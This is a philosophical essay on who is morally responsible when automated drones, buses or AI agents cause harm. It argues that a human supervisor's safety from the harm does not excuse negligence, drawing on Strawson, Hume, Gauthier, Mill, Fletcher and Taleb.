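Sparrow recognises that we cannot always punish the guilty, but he claims that guilt implies that punishment would at least be appropriate. That is plausible for war crimes but not for wrongdoing in general. Someone who forgets a promise to a friend may deserve reproach but not punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes holding people responsible mainly in terms of praise and blame, and notes that some behaviour for which people are responsible may call for neither. A machine that we could never punish might therefore still be a fitting target of blame.

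Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, argues that some future robots will be morally responsible for what they do. A robot that works among people has to cope with situations its programmers did not foresee, and people learn to do this partly from one another's criticism. A useful robot will therefore need an internal state that registers when it has done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and that changes how it behaves afterwards. Cogley calls this state "machine guilt" and does not require it to feel like anything. Blame marks an act as wrong and invites the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. Cogley concludes that a robot can deserve blame within the field it was trained for if it can do wrong, acknowledge it and tell its critics what it is changing.

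Cogley concedes that punishment, strictly speaking, must harm the one punished. He therefore writes "punishment*" for doing the same things to a robot that cannot be seriously harmed, such as disabling it to express condemnation. We may hurt human offenders because the pain of guilt helps them learn, but a robot that learns without pain does not need it. We should be suspicious of any desire to hurt offenders because we enjoy it.

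Whether a machine can bear part of the blame depends on what blame is for. Gogoshin's *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (2024) surveys the main accounts. Some philosophers think blame exists to regulate behaviour, and machine guilt would serve that purpose well. Miranda Fricker thinks blame aims to inspire remorse, a "pained moral perception" of the wrong, which a robot that feels no pain cannot have. Others hold that wrongdoers deserve blame because they knowingly did wrong, whether or not blaming them does any good. Gogoshin assumes that AI cannot be responsible in this last sense.

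A spam filter records an error when a user corrects it and sorts later messages differently, but it is not guilty of anything. Cogley would reply that a spam filter is not sensitive to moral considerations, whereas the robots he imagines would be. So the disagreement is about whether something that feels nothing can respond to moral reasons.

### Feeling and moral reasons

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a machine cannot bear part of the responsibility. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly as people do but has no experiences, so it feels no joy in saving a life or guilt about ending one. Véliz thinks algorithms are like this in the tasks they perform, and objects to Sparrow's talk of weapons that "choose" their targets because such language is appropriate only for moral agents.

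Véliz argues that a being that cannot feel cannot have moral reasons, because to have a moral reason is to find that something matters, and nothing matters to such a being. Suppose that a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. On this view, the person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, which is only following an instruction. It has no desire to relieve the ache and no idea what an ache feels like.

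Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a robot would need four things to be a moral agent: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Semler argues that none of them requires consciousness. A person can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport accordingly, without the belief feeling like anything. A robot without feelings could likewise respond to moral reasons by noticing, for example, that a short cut would injure a bystander, counting that against the short cut, and being able to choose another route because of it.

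Moral understanding is the most contested item. Semler points out that people who have never been refugees can understand why it matters that someone is one, and that we know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer although we cannot imagine what its suffering is like. Véliz answers that a moral agent doesn't need to have felt every kind of pain, but must have felt some. Everyone in Semler's examples has. Semler admits that this part of the argument is speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, but asks why a little first-hand pain should make such a difference. If a zombie injured someone, could explain exactly why that was wrong, and offered to compensate the victim, it is hard to say what else it would need to understand.

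Semler's view fits better with Fischer and Ravizza's account of control, since their test for responsiveness to reasons does not mention feelings. But they also require the agent to accept, in some sense, that others may hold it responsible. A robot could easily produce the sentence "I accept responsibility", but it is much less clear what would make that sentence true.

### Current AI agents

Most of these arguments concern machines that do not exist. Semler denies that simple chatbots are moral agents and expects artificial moral agents to be a long way off. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a split among philosophers. Some think a sufficiently complex system could in principle be a moral agent, while others think current systems lack something essential, such as consciousness or the ability to act for reasons. Both groups can agree that no system now in use is a moral agent.

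Some older arguments have nevertheless become less convincing. Véliz wrote in 2021 that people can program an algorithm but can't persuade it with good reasons. But an AI agent built on a language model will often change its plan when a user explains that the plan would hurt someone.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models still do not act for reasons. A model turns its input into probabilities for possible outputs and then selects one, partly at random. Keshet denies that this randomness amounts to choice, and Sparrow would agree. Keshet also holds that the model's words have only borrowed meaning and that the model does not commit itself to what it produces.

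The appeal to probabilities is not decisive. A person might act for reasons even if a neuroscientist could describe their brain cells without mentioning any. Cogley similarly argues that we should not fault robots for lacking free will, because it is an open question whether people have it in any deep sense. Keshet's point about commitment is harder to answer. People who apologise for booking the wrong flight take on an obligation to put it right, and others can hold them to it. An AI agent may produce the same apology but begin its next session with no record of the booking.

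*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes moral competence, the ability to make good moral judgements, from moral agency and from being something that others can wrong. It cites findings that models overlook violations of human values, express different values when a prompt is reworded, and judge cases inconsistently. These failures count against attributing robust moral competence to current models. They also matter for Fischer and Ravizza's test, which requires an agent to recognise reasons in an understandable pattern.

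People are inconsistent too, and better models may be less so. On Semler's view, consistent moral judgement would bring a machine closer to being responsible, but no improvement in performance would be enough for Véliz unless it also showed that the machine could feel.

For now, neither side gives us good grounds to blame a drone's software or an AI agent. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, separates the question of who can be held accountable from the question of whether the agent understands the norms that apply to it. In their part of a joint paper, *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who work on ethical machines, want the people who designed and built a machine to take the blame for its unethical behaviour. They are also glad that their machines are not full moral agents,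 because they do not want the machines to be able to act unethically.

### Shared and divided responsibility

If a future drone were a responsible agent, Sparrow's third premise would imply that no one else was responsible for its actions. Sparrow calls this an oversimplification in a note and allows that others may share some responsibility because they assisted an agent or created the circumstances in which it acted. He still thinks that we can't attribute an autonomous agent's actions to anyone else, because they are the agent's own.

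In the 1980s, Michael Zimmerman gave the classic reason for rejecting the idea that blame is divided among the people involved. If two people deliberately push someone's car over a cliff, neither person's blame is halved because the other helped. Each may be fully to blame, because what a person deserves depends on what that person did, knew and could control.

The weight of the car may affect how responsible each person is. If either person could have pushed it over alone, each push was enough to destroy it. If it took both of them, each push only contributed, and each person is arguably a little less responsible than someone who did it alone. But a gust of wind that supplied the missing force would reduce a pusher's responsibility just as much, so the reduction doesn't depend on the other pusher being a person. The paper *who is responsible* goes further and argues that two killers who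 coordinate can each treat the other's help as part of the background, like the mechanism of a gun, so each is as responsible as a lone killer.

Blomberg argues in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* that a person can be fully to blame for what someone else freely chooses to do, if the person intentionally creates the conditions for that action and thereby causes it. If Blomberg is right, another agent's free choice does not by itself excuse anyone else. Few supervisors intend the machine's errors, however, so their blame usually has to come from neglecting a duty.

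In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) similarly conclude that people can be responsible for how they supervise an agent that is not quite responsible itself. They accept that a child may do something terrible that no adult could have foreseen, in which case nobody may be fully responsible. But they have no doubt that commanders who abduct children, arm them and lead them into unjust killings are responsible. Their other example is closer to ordinary supervision. Learner drivers are nearly competent, but it is still negligent to hand one the keys and not go along, or to sit in the passenger seat and give no guidance.

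Several people can also owe an explanation at once, since answerability does not require fault. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener counts as answerable everyone who caused the harm and had a duty to guard against it. After a fatal crash by a self-driving vehicle, these might include the user, the engineers, the testers and the designers of the driver's display. Kiener thinks the practical problem is too many responsible people, although later critics and defenders of responsibility gaps disagree about whether answerability is enough.

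### What the machine's status changes for the supervisor

If the machine is not a responsible agent, its error causes the harm in the same way as a faulty motor. The supervisor in version one is still to blame for ignoring the alert. An article from the Prindle Institute illustrates this with the example of an adult who shares control of a risky activity and can be responsible for it without fully controlling how it goes. However, the blame the machine cannot bear does not pass to the supervisor. The supervisor in version three had only two seconds to act and does not become guilty just because there is nobody else to accuse.

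If the machine is a responsible agent, it shares the blame with the supervisor in version one but does not excuse them. A supervisor might reasonably leave more to such a machine, as an airline captain leaves some of the flying to a trusted first officer. But it is the machine's reliability that justifies this, so leaving as much to a dependable autopilot with no moral understanding would be equally reasonable. The supervisor's blame therefore depends on duty, control and knowledge, whether or not the machine is a responsible agent.

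As far as anyone can tell, the drone would not suffer from a crash or from deletion, so it cannot be harmed or punished in the ordinary sense. The supervisor is also safe from the crash, but can suffer from punishment like anyone else. Sparrow's case for excusing the machine therefore does not extend to the supervisor, because it depends on the machine's inability to suffer from punishment.

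## Whether being safe from the harm excuses the supervisor

To some people, a supervisor who was never in danger looks like a spectator at someone else's accident. The argument against them is short:

1. Whether a person is blameworthy for a harm depends on how much control they had, what they knew or should have known, and how much regard they showed for the people affected.
2. Whether the harm could also have reached that person changes none of these.
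3. Being safe from the harm is therefore no excuse.

The idea that regard for others matters comes from P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*. Strawson noticed that when someone treads on our hand, it may hurt just as much whether they slipped or acted out of contempt, but we resent the contempt in a way we don't resent the slip. He called resentment, gratitude and similar feelings "reactive attitudes" because they are reactions to the good or ill will that people show one another.

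Most excuses change our view of a person's will. Pamela Hieronymi lists the usual ones in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*: the person was innocently ignorant, it was an accident, someone had threatened their life, or someone had pushed them. In each case we learn that "the will was not ill". We also suspend resentment towards very young children and people with serious mental illnesses because, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, we don't take their actions to show a lack of good will. "I was never in danger" doesn't excuse the supervisor in either way, because it doesn't show that they cared about the pedestrian or that they were incapable of caring.

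Being in danger can change what people know and how well they control a system, but we can judge those differences directly, so they need not undermine the second premise. Someone inside a vehicle may feel a wheel shudder before any warning appears, and fear may make them alert or make them freeze. A supervisor whose camera showed too little has an excuse, and would have the same excuse in the driver's seat if a dirty windscreen had hidden just as much.

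### The same failure on a bus and at a desk

To see whether safety matters by itself, we can compare two supervisors who differ only in whether they are safe. Suppose that two automated buses run identical routes in two towns, each with one passenger and one supervisor who has a stop button. Amira rides at the front of her bus. Ben watches his from an office forty miles away, with the same view and no noticeable delay. One morning, both buses fail to recognise a lowered barrier, and a warning appears for twenty seconds. Amira and Ben both read and understand it, but neither presses the button, because an emergency stop would spoil their punctuality record and they think the bus will probably stop in time without them. Both buses hit the barrier. Each passenger breaks a wrist, and Amira bruises her knee.

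Amira and Ben had the same duty, information and power to stop the bus, and they ignored the warning for the same bad reason. The only excuse Ben could have that Amira lacks is that the barrier could not hurt him. But telling his passenger, "I saw the warning, but I was forty miles away," would not answer the passenger's complaint about an injured wrist.

The excuse also has strange consequences. If safety excused people, Amira would be a little less to blame for the passenger's injury if she fastened her seat belt, and less still if she moved to a padded seat at the back with a second stop button. She would not be to blame at all if she got off at the last stop before the barrier and supervised the rest of the journey on her phone.

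If Amira had broken both legs, people might still treat her more gently. A court might decide that she had suffered enough, and the passenger might feel sorry for her. Those are reasons for a lighter sentence, but they don't make her decision any better, because they arise from what happened to her after she made it.

The pair also shows that exposure to the risk can be evidence of a supervisor's regard for others. If Ben would have pressed the button at once had he been on the bus, his inaction reveals that he cared less about the passenger's safety than about his own. Amira, who took the same chance with herself, may have been too optimistic. In that case, the two differ in the regard they showed, and the difference counts against Ben rather than excusing him.

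### Judges, air traffic controllers and lifeguards

Long before drones existed, people were held responsible for harms they were safe from. A judge who sends someone to prison for ten years without reading the file could not defend this by saying that someone else will serve the sentence. Judges are supposed to have no personal stake in a verdict, and to step aside if they do. It would be odd if having no stake, which helps qualify a judge to decide a case, also excused the judge for deciding it badly.

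An air traffic controller is closer to a drone supervisor. The controller watches symbols on a screen and gives instructions from a building that a mid-air collision is unlikely to hit. A controller who ignores a warning that two aircraft are converging in order to finish a conversation is as safe as controllers almost always are. If that safety were an excuse, hardly any controller could be to blame for a collision, however careless.

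The lifeguard's case is different because a lifeguard has to leave the safety of the tower and enter dangerous water to rescue someone. When the surf is bad enough, nobody can reasonably demand a rescue, so the danger can excuse a lifeguard who stays on the beach. Ben's safety deprived him of this excuse, which is one of the best for failing to help someone. Pressing the button would only have delayed the timetable by a few minutes.

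All three professionals have accepted a duty, trained for it and been given real power to carry it out. The comparison doesn't apply to people who supervise in name only, but they would be just as powerless if they were inside the vehicle.

### Reasons for care and the Ring of Gyges

Amira had two reasons to stop the bus. One was self-interest, since a crash could hurt her. The other was her passenger's claim on her, since a crash could hurt the passenger too. Ben's passenger had the same claim on him. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on the ethics of human-like AI, holds that duties arise partly because some people can be harmed by others. Such a duty does not require that each person be able to harm the other.

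If Ben is careful only when he fears for his own safety, moving him to an office removes his motive for care. His employer should worry about that, and people who want decision-makers to have "skin in the game" are trying to restore that motive. But Ben owed the passenger care all along, whether or not that duty motivated him.

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells a well-known story about someone who can do wrong in safety. A shepherd called Gyges takes a gold ring from a corpse and discovers that turning it makes him invisible. He then seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes over the kingdom. Glaucon imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man, and predicts that both would steal and kill as they pleased. He concludes that people act justly only because they have to.

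Plato's Glaucon does not believe this himself and wants Socrates to refute it by showing that a just person is happier than an unjust one, even if the unjust one has a perfect reputation and the just one is thought a villain. The story is therefore about whether a person who can get away with anything has a reason to behave well, and whether anyone in that position would.

Glaucon never doubts that the ring-wearer is still responsible, and he calls the man's actions unjust. If invisibility made murder blameless, the just man could kill while wearing the ring and remain just, so the comparison would prove nothing about his character.

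Glaucon's prediction could affect responsibility only if it meant that nobody could resist the ring, because the wearer might then lack control. But Glaucon describes people who follow their desires because they can, not because they are unable to stop. A thief who would leave a market stall alone because it belonged to his mother can still pass Fischer and Ravizza's test for control.

The ring also differs from Ben's protection because it prevents anyone from catching the wearer, who therefore can't be sanctioned. Ben is safe from the barrier, but he could still be sanctioned because his name is on the shift log.

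### Duties between people who can hurt each other

Before he tells the story, Glaucon reports a theory about the origin of justice that leads to a more serious objection. According to this theory, people would most like to wrong others and go unpunished, and would least like to suffer wrongs without being able to retaliate. Since most people can't have the first without risking the second, they agree not to wrong each other. Thomas Hobbes made a similar idea famous in the seventeenth century when he described life without government as a war of everyone against everyone.

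David Hume thought that the rules of justice, by which he mainly meant rules about property, exist because they are useful and don't apply when they aren't. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, he argues that people with unlimited supplies of everything would never have invented property, and that the survivors of a shipwreck may seize whatever will save them. Perfect generosity would also make justice unnecessary, and a virtuous man who fell among ruffians would have to think only of his own safety. Hume also imagines rational creatures living among us, too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He says we ought to treat them gently, but that they would have no rights against us, because society "supposes a degree of equality".

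Gauthier gives a modern version in *Morals by agreement*. When members of a group pursue only their own interests, they often end up worse off than they could have been. Rational people would therefore agree to limits on what they do, and Gauthier takes morality to consist of these limits.

A supervisor could use these ideas to deny having had any duty. "I respect limits on what I do to other people because they respect limits on what they do to me," the supervisor might say. "The pedestrian can't do anything to me, so I gain nothing by being careful. I broke no obligation, so I can't be blamed." If this were right, we would have to ask whether the supervisor was exposed to harm before asking about control or knowledge.

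Most supervisors are less safe than this defence implies. The bus Ben supervises cannot hurt him, but he crosses roads that other automated buses use and relies on their supervisors to stop them. A general rule that supervisors must respond to warnings therefore benefits him, along with nearly everyone else. The agreement Gauthier has in mind covers general rules like this one, so it can bind Ben even at times when nobody can hurt him.

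That reply fails for a supervisor who lives far away, never goes near an automated vehicle and has nothing to gain from the people at risk. Eggers points out in *A challenge to contractarianism* that Gauthier's agreement is hypothetical, so small children and people in comas are not excluded from protection merely because they can't consent. But people with nothing to offer can still be excluded, because Gauthier's bargainers know who they are and how strong their position is. A supervisor who needs nothing from a pedestrian has no reason to make concessions.

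Gauthier's theory may release the distant supervisor from any duty, but this seems more like a flaw in the theory than evidence that the supervisor has no duty, because the theory gives the least protection to the people who most need it. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* defends theories of this kind by arguing that they can protect vulnerable people, but accepts that they can't guarantee it. A pedestrian's claim not to have a drone dropped on them seems stronger than a protection that isn't guaranteed.

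Hume's view does not wholly excuse the supervisor. His "laws of humanity" still require us to treat the weak creatures gently, so anyone who carelessly let a drone fall on one of them would be callous and open to blame. But the creatures have no standing to demand better treatment as their right, although Annette Baier notes in *Hume on Resentment* that they can resent their position. On Hume's view, then, a powerless pedestrian might be angry with the supervisor and yet have no right to an explanation.

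Hume's own examples make this hard to accept. He writes that Europeans' superiority over native peoples "tempted" them to imagine they owed those peoples no justice, and that they treated them without even humanity. Hume seems to think the Europeans were mistaken, but if their only mistake was to overestimate their power, they would have been in the right if they had had better weapons.

### Wrongness and deserved punishment

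As *Bain's Theory of Moral Judgment and the Development of Mill's Utilitarianism* explains, John Stuart Mill observed in the final chapter of *Utilitarianism* that we call an action wrong when we believe the person who did it ought to be punished. This was how he distinguished immoral acts from those that merely fail to do as much good as possible. He counted other people's disapproval and the reproaches of one's own conscience as punishment, along with legal penalties.

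Mill held that an act is wrong only if the person ought to be punished for it, and this test might excuse a supervisor who can't be traced. Utilitarians think that punishment is bad in itself and that only its good effects can justify it. If nobody can reach the supervisor, attempts at punishment achieve nothing, so perhaps it isn't true that the supervisor ought to be punished. By Mill's test, the supervisor would then have done nothing wrong.

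But Mill thought that a duty can exist even when enforcing it would be unwise. He said that there may be practical reasons not to enforce a duty, but that the person who owes it would have no right to complain if others did. He also thought that we regret being unable to enforce an obligation, which would make no sense if there were no obligation. If duties existed only where they could be enforced, whether a supervisor did wrong by ignoring a warning could depend on whether the country they were in had an extradition treaty.

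Conscience is also harder to escape than the police. Some people who deserve to feel guilty may not, but Mill's test depends on what they deserve to feel.

None of this makes exposure to the crash relevant, because a crash is not a punishment. *Justification of Punishment* notes that, by definition, punishment is for an offence and falls on the offender, and that a system of hurting scapegoats would hardly count as punishment. Amira's bruised knee does not depend on any offence, since she would still have bruised it if she had pressed the button at once and the brakes had failed.

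### Blame between people who can resent each other

Strawson's account of blame supports the argument's first premise, but other philosophers have used it in a way that threatens the second. If blaming people means resenting them, hearing their reply and perhaps forgiving them, blame may belong only in relationships where both sides can be hurt. Vallor and Vierkant develop this idea in detail for automated systems in *Find the Gap* (2024).

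Vallor and Vierkant start by playing down the importance of control and knowledge to responsibility. Tiredness, hunger and unnoticed biases affect our decisions, and people often invent reasons for what they have done, yet we still hold one another responsible. Following Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, they think this is justified because it makes people more responsible over time. On this view, being responsible is a skill, like mountain biking, and people maintain it partly by noticing how others react to them. But a victim's anger can improve only someone who is open to it and can feel shame or guilt, or fear exclusion. Vallor and Vierkant worry that automated systems increasingly put people beyond the reach of such reactions, and they call this the vulnerability gap.

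In one example, a doctor's wrong diagnosis leaves a patient permanently disabled. The doctor may never find out why they made the mistake, but both doctor and patient know that the doctor has to answer for it, and the doctor's reputation, confidence and income are at risk. In a second version, the patient uploads test results and an automated system makes the same mistake. A medical professional, working in a team with engineers and data scientists, occasionally checks samples of the system's diagnoses but has never met the patient. In this version, it is unclear who has to answer to the patient for the mistake.

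The professional in the second version resembles a supervisor at a desk. But the doctor in the first version is just as safe from the patient's disease, and is exposed instead to the patient's reaction and its consequences, which are forms of sanction. Vallor and Vierkant's argument therefore does not support the idea that responsible people must be exposed to the harm itself.

Exposure to the reaction also seems unlikely to decide who is to blame. Vallor and Vierkant add a version in which the distant professional invented, built and deployed the diagnostic system alone. They think this person is clearly answerable, and infer that the gap arises because so many people are usually involved. But the inventor also chose to use an unpredictable system on patients, so control and knowledge explain their verdict at least as well.

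Another of their examples is an airline help-desk employee. Automated systems have cancelled a passenger's flight and chosen a replacement, and the employee can do little except point to an app. The employee is fully exposed to the passenger's anger, but Vallor and Vierkant agree that blaming the employee would be unfair. The obvious explanation is that the employee has no control, although Vallor and Vierkant call the control condition a red herring.

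Strawson extended blame beyond the two people involved. According to the Open University's guide to his essay, he moves from personal resentment to more general versions of the same attitudes, such as indignation on someone else's behalf. A stranger who reads about the broken shoulder can be indignant with a supervisor they will never meet, even though neither can do anything to the other.

Vallor and Vierkant are right that a supervisor can't learn from blame they never hear. If the pedestrian's complaint goes no further than a call centre, the supervisor may ignore the next alert too. That is a good reason to pass the complaint on, but it doesn't mean the supervisor did nothing to deserve it.

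### Susienka on bearing the moral weight

The objections so far concern what a supervisor owes other people, or what others may do in response. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, asks instead what kind of being should make a grave decision about someone's life. Her examples are mostly judges and doctors, and she thinks something is missing when they hand their decisions to AI, even if the AI decides correctly.

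Susienka's argument relies on what Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which people are owed simply because they are human moral agents. When a court sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, Susienka thinks the person affected deserves a decision-maker who understands what the decision will mean for them in particular and accepts it as their own. She calls this bearing the moral weight. In her view, AI cannot do this because it lacks self-consciousness, emotions, a body like ours and the shared vulnerability that gives rise to compassion. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some serious cases.

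Susienka's "shared vulnerability" requires a decision-maker who can be harmed in some ways and therefore understands what harm is, much as Véliz requires a moral agent to have felt some pain. The decision-maker need not be exposed to the harm in question. Susienka's judges will not serve the sentences they impose, and her doctors do not have their patients' illnesses. A man can be a compassionate obstetrician although he will never go into labour. Requiring exposure would make Amira the right person to supervise a bus and rule out Ben, but Ben qualifies wherever he sits because he has felt pain.

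Being vulnerable in this general way doesn't guarantee that a person will bear the weight of a decision. A judge who copies a sentence from a computer screen can be hurt like anyone else, but has not thought about the defendant. Susienka warns that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, has often become a stand-alone tool in practice, although nobody intended it to be one. She also doubts that assigning people to check an AI's decisions would solve the problem, because they face pressure to agree with it and are further removed from the people affected.

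Much therefore depends on whether decision-makers pay proper attention to the person their decision affects. Vulnerability may make that attention possible, but we criticise them for failing to pay it. Ben is therefore not excused if he treats a warning about his passenger as a problem for his punctuality record, because he has failed to take his decision seriously and, as a human, could have done better.

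Susienka's view does not clearly apply to every supervisor. She sets aside automated vehicles and weapons because they often leave people too little time to take back control, and she focuses on relationships such as the one between doctor and patient. A drone supervisor has no such relationship with the people walking underneath. She also accepts that some people might reasonably prefer an AI judge, for example if human judges have a history of treating people like them unfairly. Similarly, many pedestrians would presumably prefer a drone that never falls to one that might fall but whose supervisor feels how serious that would be.

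### A supervisor exposed to neither harm nor sanction

Suppose the supervisor in version one, who ignores the alert because landing would make the delivery late, is a contractor on another continent, working under a false name for an agency that keeps no records. The drone can't hurt the contractor, who is as safe as Ben. No court, employer or pedestrian will ever find out who was at the desk, so the contractor can also escape detection, like the shepherd with the ring.

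The contractor is as much to blame as Ben. Control and knowledge are the same as in version one, and the contractor still cared more about a parcel than about the people on the pavement. Gauthier's theory might imply otherwise, for the reasons that made it unconvincing earlier. Hume could call the contractor inhumane, and Mill could say that the contractor deserves a guilty conscience whether or not they have one.

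The contractor still owes the pedestrian an answer after disappearing, just as a borrower who disappears still owes the money. The disappearance matters a great deal to the pedestrian, who loses any chance of an explanation, an apology or compensation from the person responsible.

The case is harder if the contractor feels no guilt. Some people feel none because they have stopped caring, and that is part of what we blame them for. Others may be unable to understand that another person's injury counts as a reason for anything. Philosophers disagree about whether such people are blameworthy. If they are not, this incapacity is what excuses them, and it would still excuse them if they were on the bus with Amira.

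Distance can also excuse people by keeping them ignorant. If the agency told the contractor that the flights on the screen were recordings for a training exercise, and the contractor reasonably believed it, then the contractor is not to blame for the broken shoulder, and the agency probably is. In the original case, the agency is to blame as well as the contractor, because it chose to keep no records so that nobody could question its staff. The delivery company is also at fault if it knew this when it hired the agency, and the pedestrian at least knows where to find the company.

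## Whether unshared risk demands more of the supervisor

Being safe from a harm does not excuse the supervisor, and it might make their moral position worse. People who risk only the safety of others seem to owe them something extra, such as compensation, a stake in the outcome, or more care than we could ask of someone who shared the danger.

### Risks that run in one direction

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argued that accident victims have a right to compensation when the risk that harmed them was nonreciprocal, meaning greater in degree and different in order from any risk they imposed in return. Two aircraft in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so a pilot who hits another aircraft owes damages only if they flew carelessly. A homeowner does nothing to endanger the aircraft overhead, so if one crashes into the house, the aircraft's owner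 and pilot must pay even if they took every reasonable precaution.

Fletcher's underlying principle is that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. We have to accept the risks we all impose on one another, such as those of ordinary driving or keeping a dog, but not additional ones. Under the rival approach, which weighs the harms of a risky activity against its benefits, the pedestrian would get no compensation if drone deliveries were useful enough and the operator took reasonable care.

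A pedestrian under a drone is in the homeowner's position. On Fletcher's view, the pedestrian has a right to compensation even in version three, where the alert came too late for the supervisor to help. But the company created the risk by flying the drone and hired the supervisor to reduce it, so it is the more obvious party to pay. Fletcher also says a nonreciprocal risk does not by itself justify banning the activity or punishing anyone. His argument therefore supports compensating the pedestrian, but not blaming the supervisor more.

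Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to give nonreciprocity even this role. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. A consequence of Fletcher's own account supports this criticism. He allows that negligent drivers may impose reciprocal risks on one another, and then none would owe the others anything. By the same reasoning, two supervisors who read their phones while their drones fly over each other's houses would owe each other nothing, although either could easily have looked up. Slavny's considerations give a more sensible result. Whether or not the supervisor is also in danger, they usually favour the pedestrian, who can't dodge a falling drone and gains nothing from a stranger's parcel.

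### Skin in the game

Taleb and Sandis (2013) argue in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* that compensation is not enough, and that anyone involved in an action that might harm others should have to be "exposed to some damage, regardless of context". Their favourite precedent is Hammurabi's code, which condemned a builder to death if a house collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knows more about the foundations than any inspector, and a threat to the builder's own life discourages cutting corners where nobody will check.

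They give three reasons for the rule. The most familiar is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when others bear the consequences of one's errors. A banker who receives a bonus in good years and returns nothing in bad ones has a reason to take risks that the bank's shareholders would reject.

Their second reason is that people can hide rare losses. Taleb and Sandis model someone who receives a share of the gains in each good period and keeps the job until the first bad one. If *s* is that share, *G* the average gain in a good period and *p* the chance that a period is good, the person's expected total pay over a long career is approximately

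*s* × *G* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

The last part of the formula is the expected number of good periods before the first bad one, which is 9 if *p* is 0.9 and 99 if *p* is 0.99. The formula does not include the size of the eventual loss. Suppose one investment loses 5 in one month out of ten, while another with the same gains loses 1,000 in one month out of a hundred. The second has average losses twenty times as high, but whoever chooses it can expect to be paid for eleven times as long. A supervisor who silences doubtful alerts makes a similar trade, because deliveries run on time for months and the rare crash hurts someone else.

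The third reason is that exposure to the risk removes dangerous people. Bad drivers eventually die in crashes and stop killing others, and forecasters who bet their own money on bad forecasts go bankrupt. A supervisor at a desk survives every crash and can keep supervising. However, the crash that kills a bad driver may also kill a passenger, and an employer can dismiss a careless supervisor before a crash happens.

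The "skin in the game" rule allows the person responsible to suffer a different kind of loss from the person harmed. Taleb and Sandis think helicopter mechanics should be ready to fly in the aircraft they repair, but they don't expect the maker of a cancer drug to take it. They cite a Talmudic discussion of how "an eye for an eye" would apply to an offender who was already blind, and they accept the loss of money or reputation as a substitute. Ben, who supervises his bus from an office forty miles away, can therefore satisfy the rule without riding on it, as long as he would lose something if his passenger were injured, whereas the untraceable contractor breaks it.

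### A worked example

Some invented figures show how moral hazard affects a supervisor. Suppose a drone's landing plan contains a dangerous error on one flight in a thousand. The supervisor can check the plan before each flight, which takes time and effort worth 2 and catches 80% of errors. A missed error does 1,000,000 of harm to other people. It also costs the supervisor 1,000 on average, perhaps because there is a 2% chance that someone will trace the mistake and impose a fine of 50,000.

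A check prevents an accident with a probability of 0.001 × 0.8, or 0.0008. It is therefore worth 0.0008 × 1,000,000 = 800 to others, but only 0.0008 × 1,000 = 0.8 to the supervisor. Since the check costs 2, a purely self-interested supervisor will skip it. The result changes once a missed error costs the supervisor more than 2,500:

| What a missed error costs the supervisor | Value of a check to the supervisor | Does a self-interested supervisor check? |
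|---|---|---|
| The original sanction (1,000) | 0.8 | No |
| A larger sanction (3,000) | 2.4 | Yes |
| The original sanction plus 1% of the harm (11,000) | 8.8 | Yes |

Tracing 6% of missed errors instead of 2% would also produce the second row, because it would raise the expected sanction to 3,000 without a larger fine. The employer could instead keep the expected sanction at 1,000 and make checking worthwhile by redesigning the screen so that a check costs only 0.5.

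Supervisors would not need any of this if they gave other people's losses even one five-hundredth of the weight of their own, because a check would then be worth a further 1.6 to them and they would do it. Skipping the check for selfish reasons therefore shows very little regard for the people below.

The example also shows why such carelessness is hard to spot. About 61% of supervisors who never check will get through their first 500 flights without an error. Their records will look just like those of careful colleagues, and they will have saved time. Taleb and Sandis argue that if one action in a thousand ends in tragedy, people can't defend doing it thousands of times by saying that each occasion was probably harmless. The same applies to a supervisor who skips the check on 5,000 flights and should expect five dangerous errors.

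### Conduct, fairness and responsibility

People who say supervisors should share the risk may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own argument: that sharing the risk improves supervisors' conduct, that fairness requires it, or that nobody can be responsible without it.

The calculation supports the claim about conduct, at least for self-interested people who understand the odds. The result is the same whether the 3,000 is a fine or a hospital bill, so exposure to sanction can substitute for exposure to harm. But exposure does not always make people careful. Taleb and Sandis concede in a note that investing heavily in their own companies can lead overconfident chief executives to take more risk. Amira, riding at the front of her bus, was also exposed to the crash and still ignored the warning.

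The argument from fairness is that people who profit from a risk should bear some of the losses it causes. Simpson and Müller treat fairness in how a technology redistributes risk as the crucial moral question about autonomous weapons, and separate it from the question of responsibility. The complaint of unfairness is strong against the corporate managers whom Taleb and Sandis criticise. They report that American managers received more than $400 billion between 2000 and 2010, while stock market investors lost up to $2 trillion compared with keeping their money in cash or treasury bills. The complaint also applies to a delivery company that leaves pedestrians to pay their own medical bills. It is much weaker against a supervisor on an hourly wage, who gains little from the flights, and injuring the supervisor too would not help an injured pedestrian.

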